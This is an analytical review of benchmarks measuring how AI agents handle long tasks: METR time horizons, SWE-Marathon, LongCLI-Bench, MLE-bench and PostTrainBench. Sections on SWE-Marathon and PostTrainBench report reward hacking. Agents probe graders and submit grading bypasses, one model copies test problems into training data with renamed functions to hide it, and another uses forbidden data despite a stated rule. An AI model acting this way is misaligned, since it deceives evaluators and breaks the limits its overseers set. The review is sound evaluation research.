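Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right with probability 0.99, and any mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Now suppose the agent also notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten. Only one step in a thousand then does lasting damage, and the chance of success rises to $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. In general, an agent that errs at rate $e$ and repairs a share $r$ of its errors completes $n$ steps with probability

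$$P = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

With these numbers, the chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps without repairs and about 693 steps with them.

In the formula, repairing 90% of errors helps exactly as much as making 90% fewer. Recovery matters more in practice because agents make errors so often. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of very long software projects, found that 8 to 13% of tool calls returned an error, depending on the scaffold. At 8%, an agent would get through 100 calls without an error about once in 4,000 attempts. Agents still completed some of the projects, so they must recover from most such errors. Recovery is fairly easy when there is an error message, but a mistake that produces no message, like Fable 5.1's misconfigured builds, is more likely to go uncorrected.

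The assumption that steps fail independently is doubtful. A mistake left in the code can make later steps harder, so that long tasks go worse than the formula predicts. But failures also cluster in particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. When an agent reliably completes some tasks and always fails others, its average success rate falls more slowly with length than the formula predicts, and retrying does little for the tasks it cannot do.

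### METR's time horizons

METR summarises the relation between length and success in a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR's procedure has four steps:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt each task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate or a time from its own quality checks.
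2. The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for reward hacking and rescore runs where they find it.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. METR reads off the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. The 80% time horizon is then $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. For example, an agent with $h$ = 12 hours and $\beta$ = 0.8 has an 80% time horizon of only about 2.1 hours. Someone who needs an agent to be dependable should therefore look at a much lower number than the one in the headlines.

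The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times are for people new to the task's context, such as a new hire or a freelancer. An engineer who already knew the codebase would often be quicker.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% time horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

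The interval is so wide because the tasks had become too easy. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. By January 2026, when METR (2026) introduced an enlarged set of tasks, relatively few of them were still beyond the latest models. The longest tasks are scarce, and the times humans need to complete them are more often guesses. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR (2026) corrected its curve-fitting in March, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' less.

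In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of about 6.5 months for models since 2019, so growth has sped up considerably if both figures are right.

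The growth rate is better established than any single model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could distort the growth rate too.

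Equal multiples of time aren't equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for an AI grows with the time a task takes a human. Difficulty barely changes between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Part of the earlier growth in time horizons therefore overstates progress. Recent models are less affected because difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time outside that range.

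The working-week figure also applies only to work that a program can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had found earlier that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score, much as the maintainers judged patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

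### Projects that take people weeks

SWE-Marathon has 20 projects that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. In one, the agent writes a C compiler in Rust, and 896 tests compare its behaviour with an established compiler's. In another, the agent builds a working copy of the chat service Slack. Automated tests check the server, and a second agent checks the interface by using the finished site in a browser. The project's score is the lower of the two results, so a correct server with a broken interface fails.

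Desai and colleagues ran each of 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on every project, for a total of 1,300 runs with time limits of two to ten hours. No combination completed as many as 30% of its runs. Desai said in a talk that the best result at that point was 26%. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

This result is compatible with a time horizon of a working week. An agent with $h$ = 40 hours and the same illustrative $\beta$ of 0.8 would complete about 28% of tasks that take 126 hours, the geometric midpoint of SWE-Marathon's range. The models that Desai and colleagues tested probably had shorter time horizons than that, so if anything they did slightly better than METR's curve predicts. The comparison is loose because the project lengths were estimated rather than timed.

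Long runs also give agents more opportunity to cheat. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards reward hacking, such as probing the grading program, and in 10.2% it submitted work that contained a deliberate bypass. The bypass rate depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Desai and colleagues report that none of the 132 bypasses earned a passing score. This is reassuring about the methods they detected, but a bypass that passed undetected would have been counted as a legitimate success.

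SWE-Marathon also argues that telling agents not to cheat stops working once runs last for hours. Terminal-Bench was more positive about such instructions. Both could be right, since Terminal-Bench's instruction concerns looking up solutions, whereas most of SWE-Marathon's defences guard against agents that attack the grading.

Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark with a longer time limit of 20 hours. Version 2, released in September 2026, has 34 tasks, including rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig, decoding speech from magnetic recordings of the brain, and training a weather-forecasting model. Each model attempts every task five times. Each attempt is scored from 0 to 100%, and the headline figure is the average. An average of 50% could therefore mean that a model finishes half the tasks or gets halfway through all of them. The leaderboard also lists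 the best and worst of the five attempts, which helps show how dependable a model is.

Agents did far better on *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), although its projects are supposed to take people just as long. The agents had to build 22 programs from published standards, such as a decoder for zip files or a parser for the C language, each estimated to take an experienced developer weeks or months. They wrote in MoonBit, a new language with few existing programs to copy. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the 22 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15. Both finished all six easy projects, and since GPT-5.3-Codex missed only three overall, it must have finished at least five of the eight hard ones.

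The same two models scored about 15% on *LongCLI-Bench*, whose tasks take experts an average of about 17 hours. If length in human time determined success, they should have scored higher on LongCLI-Bench than on SWE-AGI. But SWE-AGI's projects have detailed written standards, a fixed interface and a compiler that catches many errors immediately. Agents could also submit a program, learn whether it had passed the private tests, and try again, whereas they normally get one attempt on LongCLI-Bench. Clear criteria for success and frequent chances to check work seem to matter at least as much as length.

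### Partial progress and complete success

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes its 20 tasks from 958 university programming assignments and 50 workflows based on real research and engineering. It excludes tasks that OpenAI's Codex agent already handled well, so low scores are partly a result of the selection. As in SWE-bench, an agent passes a task only if it satisfies every test of the new and existing features, but it also receives a step score, the share of the requirements it met.

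Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest step score for new features, 50.7%, but only 16.7% of its attempts passed. It met every new requirement in 20.0% of attempts, and in some of those it broke something else. It averaged 99.1% on the tests of existing features but passed all of them in only 78.3% of attempts. One broken feature in a hundred lowers the average only slightly but can still make the program unusable.

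The distribution of step scores is also evidence against independent steps. If Opus 4.6 had a 50.7% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements, it would meet all ten about once in 900 attempts. It actually met every requirement in a fifth of its attempts, and fewer than 30% of them in another 38.3% of attempts.

Feng and colleagues conclude that most tasks stall before 30% completion. That is true of the three open models they tested, but among the six commercial ones it holds only for GPT-5.2-Codex, and only just. They also describe the gains from self-correction as marginal, which their own results contradict:

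| Help given to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| None, best of three attempts | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Test results after each round, up to three rounds | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| A human's plan at the start | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| A human's advice on request | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Both plan and advice | 61.7% | 50.0% |

Opus 4.6 scored 30 points higher in three tries with feedback than in three tries without it. Retrying alone explains little of the improvement, so the agent must have been able to fix many faults once it knew about them. This supports the idea that recovering from errors matters more than the raw error rate. The feedback was unusually good, though, because it came from the tests that decided the score.

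The models scored only slightly higher with a human's plan than with test feedback, by 3.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 1.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Each of the 20 tasks is worth five points, so these differences are smaller than one task and only weakly support the claim that planning is the main obstacle. Opus 4.6 was faster with the plan, taking about 15 minutes compared with 44 with repeated feedback.

SlopCodeBench tests whether an agent can keep building on its own code. Each of its 36 problems starts with a small program and adds requirements in stages, with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent sees a written description with a few examples, but no tests. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* reports three scores. The core score counts checkpoints where the program passes the most important tests. The isolated score counts those where it passes all of that checkpoint's tests, and the strict score counts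 those where the agent has also solved every earlier checkpoint.

| Model | Core | Isolated | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 60.7% | 26.0% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.7% | 17.4% | 9.2% |

These are current models near the top of the leaderboard and two older ones for comparison. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, the core score rose by 16 points and the strict score by only 5. Newer models are much better at making the main features work but only a little better at getting every detail right and keeping it right.

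Much of the loss in the strict score happens before code deteriorates as a project grows. GPT-6 Astra's 16.3% corresponds to passing 32 checkpoints across 36 problems, so its very first version must have failed some test in at least four problems. More than half of the drop from its core score to its strict score comes from failing less central tests within a single checkpoint.

Snorkel AI also measures code quality, on the theory that a messy program is harder to extend. One measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complicated functions. A comparison of models does not support the theory. GPT-5.4 had the lowest erosion of any entry, at 0.28, and a strict score of 9.2%, while GPT-6 Astra had erosion of 0.56 and the highest strict score. Messy code may still make a given model perform worse, but testing that would require giving the same model clean and messy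 versions of the same program.

### Whether length itself does damage

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose such a controlled comparison for long tasks in general, to test whether a long task reveals anything that short ones of the same difficulty do not. They point out that "long" can mean several things. Renaming a hundred variables is a lot of work, but no rename depends on another. Changing a database's structure, then its storage code, then every program that reads it involves fewer stages, but each depends on the one before.

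Their method is to divide a long task into stages, each with its own test. The same agent, with the same scaffold, attempts each stage from a prepared starting point where the earlier stages are already complete. If it succeeds at stage $i$ with probability $q_i$, the prediction for the whole task is

$$P_{\text{expected}} = \prod_i q_i.$$

The agent then attempts the whole task from the beginning, and succeeds with probability $P_{\text{observed}}$. Peng and colleagues define the horizon residual as

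$$\Gamma_H = \log\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}.$$

In their example, an agent that makes each of four repairs with probability 0.8 should make all four 41% of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, the residual is about 1.41, meaning the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as the short stages predict. A residual near zero would mean compounding explains the decline. A negative residual would mean the agent does better in the full run than predicted, perhaps because it can go back and repair earlier work.

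A positive residual does not identify the cause. The agent might have damaged the code, lost track of the goal, or become distracted by a long record of earlier output. Researchers can find out by changing one thing at a time, for instance by clearing the record while leaving the code as it is.

The measurement also needs many runs. Peng and colleagues approximate its variance by dividing the odds of failure at each stage by the number of attempts at that stage, doing the same for the whole task, and adding the results. With 20 attempts at each of the four repairs and 20 at the whole task, the repairs contribute 0.05 in total and the whole task 0.45. The example's residual of 1.41 then has a margin of error of about 1.39, so even a fourfold shortfall would barely be distinguishable from zero. Five runs per project, as in SWE-Marathon and FrontierSWE, are far too few for a useful residual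 on a single project.

The best evidence that length contributes to failure comes from ChainSWE, a benchmark that Peng and colleagues cite. It links 304 software faults into 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the faults when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. The score counts individual repairs rather than complete chains, so multiplying the chances of success at each step cannot explain the drop. In the continuous runs, 318 of the 663 failures after the start of a chain involved faults that the same systems had fixed from the correct code. Agents' earlier changes therefore do make later repairs less likely to succeed, although some of these repairs may have failed because they needed an earlier fix that was missing.

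SWE-Milestone, which Peng and colleagues also discuss, shows a larger gap. Agents scored about 80% or more on separate milestones of a software project, but at most 38.0% when they worked through the milestones continuously. The gap is harder to interpret because the separate scores must first be combined into a prediction for the whole sequence.

An agent's earlier errors can also make its later work less accurate, even when the task involves no code. In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues that Peng and colleagues describe, a model kept track of a changing value over many turns. The researchers varied how many of its earlier answers were wrong while keeping the length and format of the record the same. The model was more accurate when the record contained fewer errors, so its accuracy depended on the record's content as well as its length.

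### When more time helps

ByteDance's Seed research group reached a more optimistic conclusion about accumulated history. *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks in areas such as scientific problems, software, optimisation and formal mathematics, averaging 57.2 hours of recorded human effort per task. Five models each attempted every task three times, with 12 hours per attempt. The models could test their work locally and submit it to a separate judge, which ran hidden checks and returned a score or a diagnosis.

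The average score rose smoothly along the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time the agent has worked, $S_{\max}$ is the highest score it is heading for, and $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there. If $\beta$ is 1, an agent reaches half of its maximum at $t_{\text{mid}}$, three quarters at three times $t_{\text{mid}}$, and 90% at nine times. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but METR's falls with the time a person would need, and this one rises with the time the agent spends.

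ByteDance calls this a scaling law and reports an $R^2$ of 0.998. The close fit is less remarkable than it seems because the score at any moment is the best so far, so it can never go down, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the irregular progress on each one. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. A more useful finding is that the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour curve to within about one point out of 100. This suggests that, on average, the agents did not break down as their runs went on.

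Continuous runs on EdgeBench also did better than a series of fresh starts, whereas agents in ChainSWE did better after someone had replaced their earlier work. This is probably because accumulated experience helps when agents get reliable feedback but can hurt without it. An EdgeBench agent learns from the judge which of its changes helped, and a later mistake cannot lower its best score. A ChainSWE agent has to build on whatever it left behind, including mistakes it never noticed.

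On SWE-Marathon, runs that used more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) did not pass more often. Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each project by token use. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. This does not contradict EdgeBench, which follows the same run over time rather than comparing different runs. A run that is going badly tends to last longer, so high token use can be a result of trouble rather than its cause.

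The same caution applies to summaries. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, so a scaffold may replace the older part of the record with a summary. The Terminus 2 scaffold did this in 71 runs, none of which succeeded, whereas 8.9% of its other runs did. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but the summaries may not have caused it, since only runs that had already gone on for a long time needed them.

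### Where long runs break

Desai and colleagues classified 526 failures from half of SWE-Marathon's projects, after setting aside 141 runs in which the software crashed before the agent did anything. They used GPT-5.5 to read each record and assign a main cause.

| Main cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted code that did not work | 219 | 41.6% |
| Ran out of time | 165 | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 81 | 15.4% |
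| Stopped too early | 40 | 7.6% |
| Checked its own work poorly | 21 | 4.0% |

The paper's summary emphasises poor checking and stopping early, but together these account for less than an eighth of the failures. Poor checking was much more common as a contributing factor, with GPT-5.5 finding some sign of inadequate testing in 524 of the 526 failures. Because such signs appeared in almost every failure, they are little help in identifying which failures better testing would have prevented, and Desai and colleagues do not report how often they appeared in successful runs. The share of failures attributed to reward hacking is probably too high, because any sign of cheating overrode the other causes, and some of those agents may have cheated only after failing to do the work.

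In 50 failed LongCLI-Bench runs that Feng and colleagues read, agents repeated a command that had already failed, blamed the code for a fault in the environment, or broke existing features while adding new ones. Simple coding mistakes were rare. Repetition was also associated with failure on SWE-Marathon. With the Claude Code scaffold, the success rate fell from 41.9% among runs with the least consecutive repetition of the same tool call to 3.2% among those with the most.

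Feng and colleagues say that agents fail early on LongCLI-Bench, while many SWE-Marathon agents were still working when their time ran out. But the LongCLI-Bench runs were short. GPT-5.3-Codex worked for an average of nine minutes and Opus 4.6 for 18, on tasks that take an expert about 17 hours. Their low scores are therefore poor evidence about what happens to an agent over a long run. They fit better with an agent that submits its work before checking it thoroughly.

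It is also unclear how much of the failure on long tasks is due to the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, argues that the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can complete. It distinguishes between the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can attend to, and what the system remembers between steps. A good scaffold can keep notes so that a model with a short context can get through a long task. Without stored notes, even a model with a very large context may retain nothing from its previous session.

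SWE-Marathon shows how much the scaffold, the software around the model, can affect a model's behavior. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex. Reward hacking also varied with the scaffold, accounting for 57% of GPT-5.5's classified failures in Terminus 2 and 24% in Codex.

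## Machine-learning engineering scored by a performance measure

On EdgeBench, agents kept improving while a judge scored their submissions. Machine-learning engineers can easily get such a score by setting aside part of the data, training a model on the rest and measuring its errors on the part set aside. They can repeat this as often as time allows. Benchmarks in this area therefore grade an agent by a number, such as prediction error or training time, and usually compare that number with people's results on the same problem. Agents have become very good at improving these numbers with known techniques, but they have rarely done so by inventing new techniques.

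### How MLE-bench awards a medal

Chan and colleagues took 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions, removed those organised by Kaggle users, and chose 75 of the remaining 586 by hand. They estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. By that estimate, 22 competitions take less than two hours, 38 take two to ten hours and 15 take longer. The 22 easiest make up MLE-bench Lite, which researchers often use because the full benchmark is expensive to run.

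Kaggle often keeps the test answers private even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues split the public training data again, usually setting aside a tenth of it as a new test set. The agent trains on less data than the human competitors had, and the grading program scores it on different examples but still ranks it against the original human leaderboard. In competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% earn at least a bronze medal, so an entry only slightly better than the median can win one. With 250 to 999 teams, the top 100 earn at least bronze.

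The comparison with people is loose in other ways. Human competitors often had weeks, while the agent has 24 hours but can use techniques that didn't exist when the competition ran. A perfect medal rate would also be far beyond ordinary human skill, since only nine people had each won medals in 75 different competitions when Chan and colleagues checked.

Medals can also hide real differences. *MLE-World* (2026), which trains a model to predict how machine-learning experiments will turn out, cites a contest to spot cacti in aerial photographs in which 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0 and an entry scoring 0.99996 wins no medal. In the paper's trial of 17 competitions, AIDE won gold twice as often as a rival method called Fusion, a difference of three runs out of 51. Yet Fusion submitted valid entries more often (96.1% versus 78.4%) and ranked about ten percentiles higher on average.

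### From 17% to more than 70%

The medal rate has more than quadrupled since October 2024. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports an average medal rate of 70.2% over three runs. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score without known leakage. Its agent won medals in 53 of the 75 competitions in the standard 24 hours and in 57 when given 48 hours.

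| Date | Agent | Model | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 16.9% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.6% |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 35.1% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | Disarray (flagged for leakage) | Claude, GPT and Gemini models together | 24 | 77.8% |
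| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 70.2% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 | 70.7% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 48 | 76.0% |

Small differences between the top scores mean little, because an agent's score varies from run to run. ScienceFlow's three runs won 54, 53 and 51 medals. Pro² Agent ran only once at each time limit, so some of the four extra medals it won in 48 hours may be luck.

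Better hardware explains part of the rise. MLE-bench recommends a single A10 graphics processor. Pro² Agent used a faster A100, and ScienceFlow used up to two processors. In 2024, a second processor made no clear difference to GPT-4o's results, and Chan and colleagues found no attempt to use it in the logs they read. ScienceFlow's developers estimate from their records that limiting the agent to one processor would cut its medal rate to 63.6%. Agents now use hardware that they previously ignored, which is a gain in execution, but differences in hardware make entries hard to compare. *Praxist* (2026), which describes another such agent, reports its results separately from the public leaderboard because entries there follow different conventions.

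### The leaked answers

Disarray's developers disclosed that it had used leaked test labels. MLE-bench's maintainers list four competitions in which the supplied files reveal the answers. In one, the task is to predict whether a request for a free pizza on Reddit will be granted, but a field in the data names the giver, if known, which reveals the outcome. In a competition to locate smartphones precisely, log files make a perfect score trivial. Extra files do nearly the same in a competition on kidney images, and the test files in a gesture-recognition competition contain the labels.

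These four leaks are too few to explain Disarray's lead. It finished 16.4 points, or about 12 competitions, ahead of the best unflagged entries at the time, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, which both scored 61.3%. Even if Disarray won medals in all four leaky competitions by cheating and its rivals won none there, a lead of eight would remain. Disarray may have been the better agent, or it may have had other help. Chen and colleagues exclude entries that used "test-set feedback" from their table, and Disarray does not appear in it. An agent that learns its test scores can submit the best of many attempts, which would raise its chance of a medal in every competition. Subtracting the four leaks lowers Disarray's score to 72.4%, but this is a fair estimate only if it had no other access to the test data.

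Unflagged entries may have benefited too, because the flag depends on developers reporting the problem. A model trained on every field of the pizza data could exploit the leak without its developers noticing. The four leaks together are worth at most 5.3 points. The maintainers have postponed repairs until a second version so that existing entries stay comparable.

The effect of contamination on scores is harder to bound. Chan and colleagues rewrote the competition descriptions to make them hard to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed (8.4% versus 8.5%). They do not guarantee the same for later models, which have had more opportunity to learn the winning approaches.

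### How much comes from trying many solutions

Most of these agents treat a competition as a search. AIDE drafts several complete programs, trains each one and scores it on data set aside from the training set. It then picks a promising program, asks the model to repair or improve it, and repeats this until time runs out or it has produced 500 programs. If $h(m)$ is the validation score of program $m$, the agent is looking for

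$$m^* = \arg\max_m h(m).$$

Medals depend on the hidden test score, but the program with the highest of many noisy validation scores often got that score partly by luck. In the 100-hour runs, GPT-4o's medal count sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced a better entry with a worse one.

The scaffold has recently mattered more than the model. Famou-Agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, won medals in 43.6% of competitions in October 2025. Two months later, a second version using the same model won them in 59.6%, a gain of 16 points. Switching that version to Gemini 3 Pro added about five points, bringing it to 64.4%. ScienceFlow and Pro² Agent reached 70% with models from the lightweight "Flash" lines.

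Besides searching for solutions, a scaffold can save an agent's work and manage its computing resources. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) varied the search strategy and the kinds of edit an agent could make. The best combination raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%. ScienceFlow saves its whole workspace whenever it gets a result, and the model periodically chooses whether to continue or return to an earlier save. Its score on Lite fell from 80.3% to 66.7% without that mechanism, and to 69.7% without the controller that allocates processors and stops stalled jobs.

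These experiments suggest that better search adds roughly 8 to 14 points on Lite, about a fifth to a third of the roughly 44-point rise in the top score since o1-preview. The estimate is rough because the gains may not be additive and AIDE already used search in 2024.

Choosing a good approach before the first experiment seems to matter more. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of using the same models and tools on Lite:

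| Approach | First complete solution | Best of the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Write code directly and revise it | 12.1% | 30.3% |
| Look up suitable methods first | 28.8% | 36.4% |
| Diagnose the problem, then look up methods (Pro² Agent) | 57.6% | 66.7% |

Pro² Agent won almost twice as many medals on its first attempt as the direct approach did in five attempts. Five attempts is a short search, so a longer one might narrow the difference.

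Pro² Agent keeps a list of what may be limiting its score, with possible remedies for each problem. Every remedy has a confidence $b$ between 0 and 1, and the agent next tests the one with the highest

$$\frac{b}{N+1},$$

where $N$ is the number of experiments it has already aimed at that problem. A remedy with a confidence of 0.8 drops to a priority of 0.2 after three experiments on its problem, behind an untried one at 0.3. As far as possible, the agent changes one thing at a time, so that it can tell what caused a change in the score. This is real experimental method, even if the aim is only a better prediction.

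Padigela and colleagues found a 0% success rate on ML-Dev-Bench's six tasks of this kind. This was weak evidence, since an agent with a true success rate of 30% would fail all six about one time in eight. Agents that now win medals in 70% of Kaggle competitions would almost certainly do better.

Agents' success on Kaggle problems has not carried over to every kind of data. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2026) ran AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent on 20 medical-imaging competitions, using GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models. Most entries ranked in the 0th percentile, behind essentially all human competitors. The medical subject matter is probably not the obstacle, since Pro² Agent's validation score passed the gold threshold within two hours in an MLE-bench Lite contest to detect cancer in tissue images. ReX-MLE's tasks involve larger and more complex data, longer training and specialised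 preparation. Kenia and colleagues attribute the failures to both missing domain knowledge and poor engineering. They tested an older generation of agents, so the gap may since have narrowed.

### Agents against experts and official models

RE-Bench, from METR, compares agents with human experts under equal time limits. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of evaluation tools, describes RE-Bench's seven environments, where the goal is to reduce either a loss (a measure of a model's error) or a running time. In METR's 2024 comparison, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours, and scored about twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts. Agents produced something useful quickly, but experts made better use of additional time. RE-Bench has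 since become part of the task set behind METR's time horizons, so later progress appears mainly in those results.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a larger job, which is to post-train a language model. A newly trained model, called a base model, only continues text, and post-training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. The agent is given one of four small base models and one of seven tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, programming and medical dialogue. It has ten hours on one H100 graphics processor, with internet access but no starter code, to find training data, choose a method and hand in a trained model.

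In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model's ability to write Python functions. It collected about 203,000 training examples but misjudged how long training would take. The training timed out after nearly six hours, only 38% complete, and used more than half of the agent's budget. Without help, the agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished the training and fixed an error caused by a missing file. The model solved 28.7% of the problems, up from zero, and a final round with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%.

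To combine the seven tests, Rank and colleagues weight test $i$ in proportion to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}},$$

where the two scores belong to the developers' official post-trained models and the untrained base models. Tests on which official post-training gained little therefore count for more. A point on AIME, a mathematics competition, is worth about three times as much as a point on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly.

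In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official models. In November, Chen and colleagues listed official results of 41.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.6 had closed 36% of the gap between the base and official models, and Fable 5 closed 79%. Rank and colleagues had expected scores up to about 30% to be fairly easy, because a base model often knows the answer but gives it in the wrong format. Showing the base models a few worked examples, without any training, raises their score to 18.1%, so Fable 5 must have done considerably more than fix the format.

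On individual tests, agents sometimes beat the official models. The models GPT-5.6 Sol trained average 94.4% on BFCL, compared with 85.0% for the official ones. *TrainExplorer* (2026) shows the same pattern for a single base model, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol's version scores higher than the official one on BFCL, 93.5% to 84.0%, but lower overall, 36.5% to 44.8%. Developers trained the official models for many uses at once, while the agent trains for a single test, so a higher score on that test doesn't show better engineering.

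Cheating is a serious problem on PostTrainBench. An automated judge inspects each run, and any run caught cheating receives the base model's score. The judge flagged Opus 4.6 in 12 of its 84 runs, more than any other agent. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, apparently to hide the copying. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models, but hours later it used them anyway, probably after the rule had dropped out of its context.

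These penalties may affect the rankings. Claude Opus 5 scored 1.5% on BFCL, the same as the base models, so either the judge disqualified its runs or they produced nothing usable. If it had matched Fable 5's 73.0% there, its overall score would have been about 39% instead of 34.1%.

### Tuning and invention

PostTrainBench lets agents choose their method, but Rank and colleagues found that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and always as a second stage. The agents put their effort into the data and the settings.

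*MLS-Bench* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests invention more directly. Each of its 140 tasks requires an agent to improve one component of a machine-learning system and show that the improvement holds in other settings and at other scales. The agents tested were "far from reliably surpassing human-designed methods" and were better at tuning than at inventing.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses five papers that earned distinctions at leading conferences in 2025. It keeps each paper's data, evaluation code and baselines (the existing methods used for comparison) but removes the new method. The agent has to develop its own method and beat the baselines. An agent running GPT-5 beat them in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average.

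The baselines are hard to beat. In one task, the best baseline scored 86.75% and the prize-winning method scored 88.01%, so an agent that beats the baseline at least comes close to the prize-winning result.

The agent's one success was also partial. In a task on explaining predictions from time series, it scored 0.589 on one measure, above the published method's 0.463. On the second measure it scored 0.525, below both the baseline (0.573) and the published method (0.602). Garikaparthi and colleagues count the result as a success because they average the two scores.

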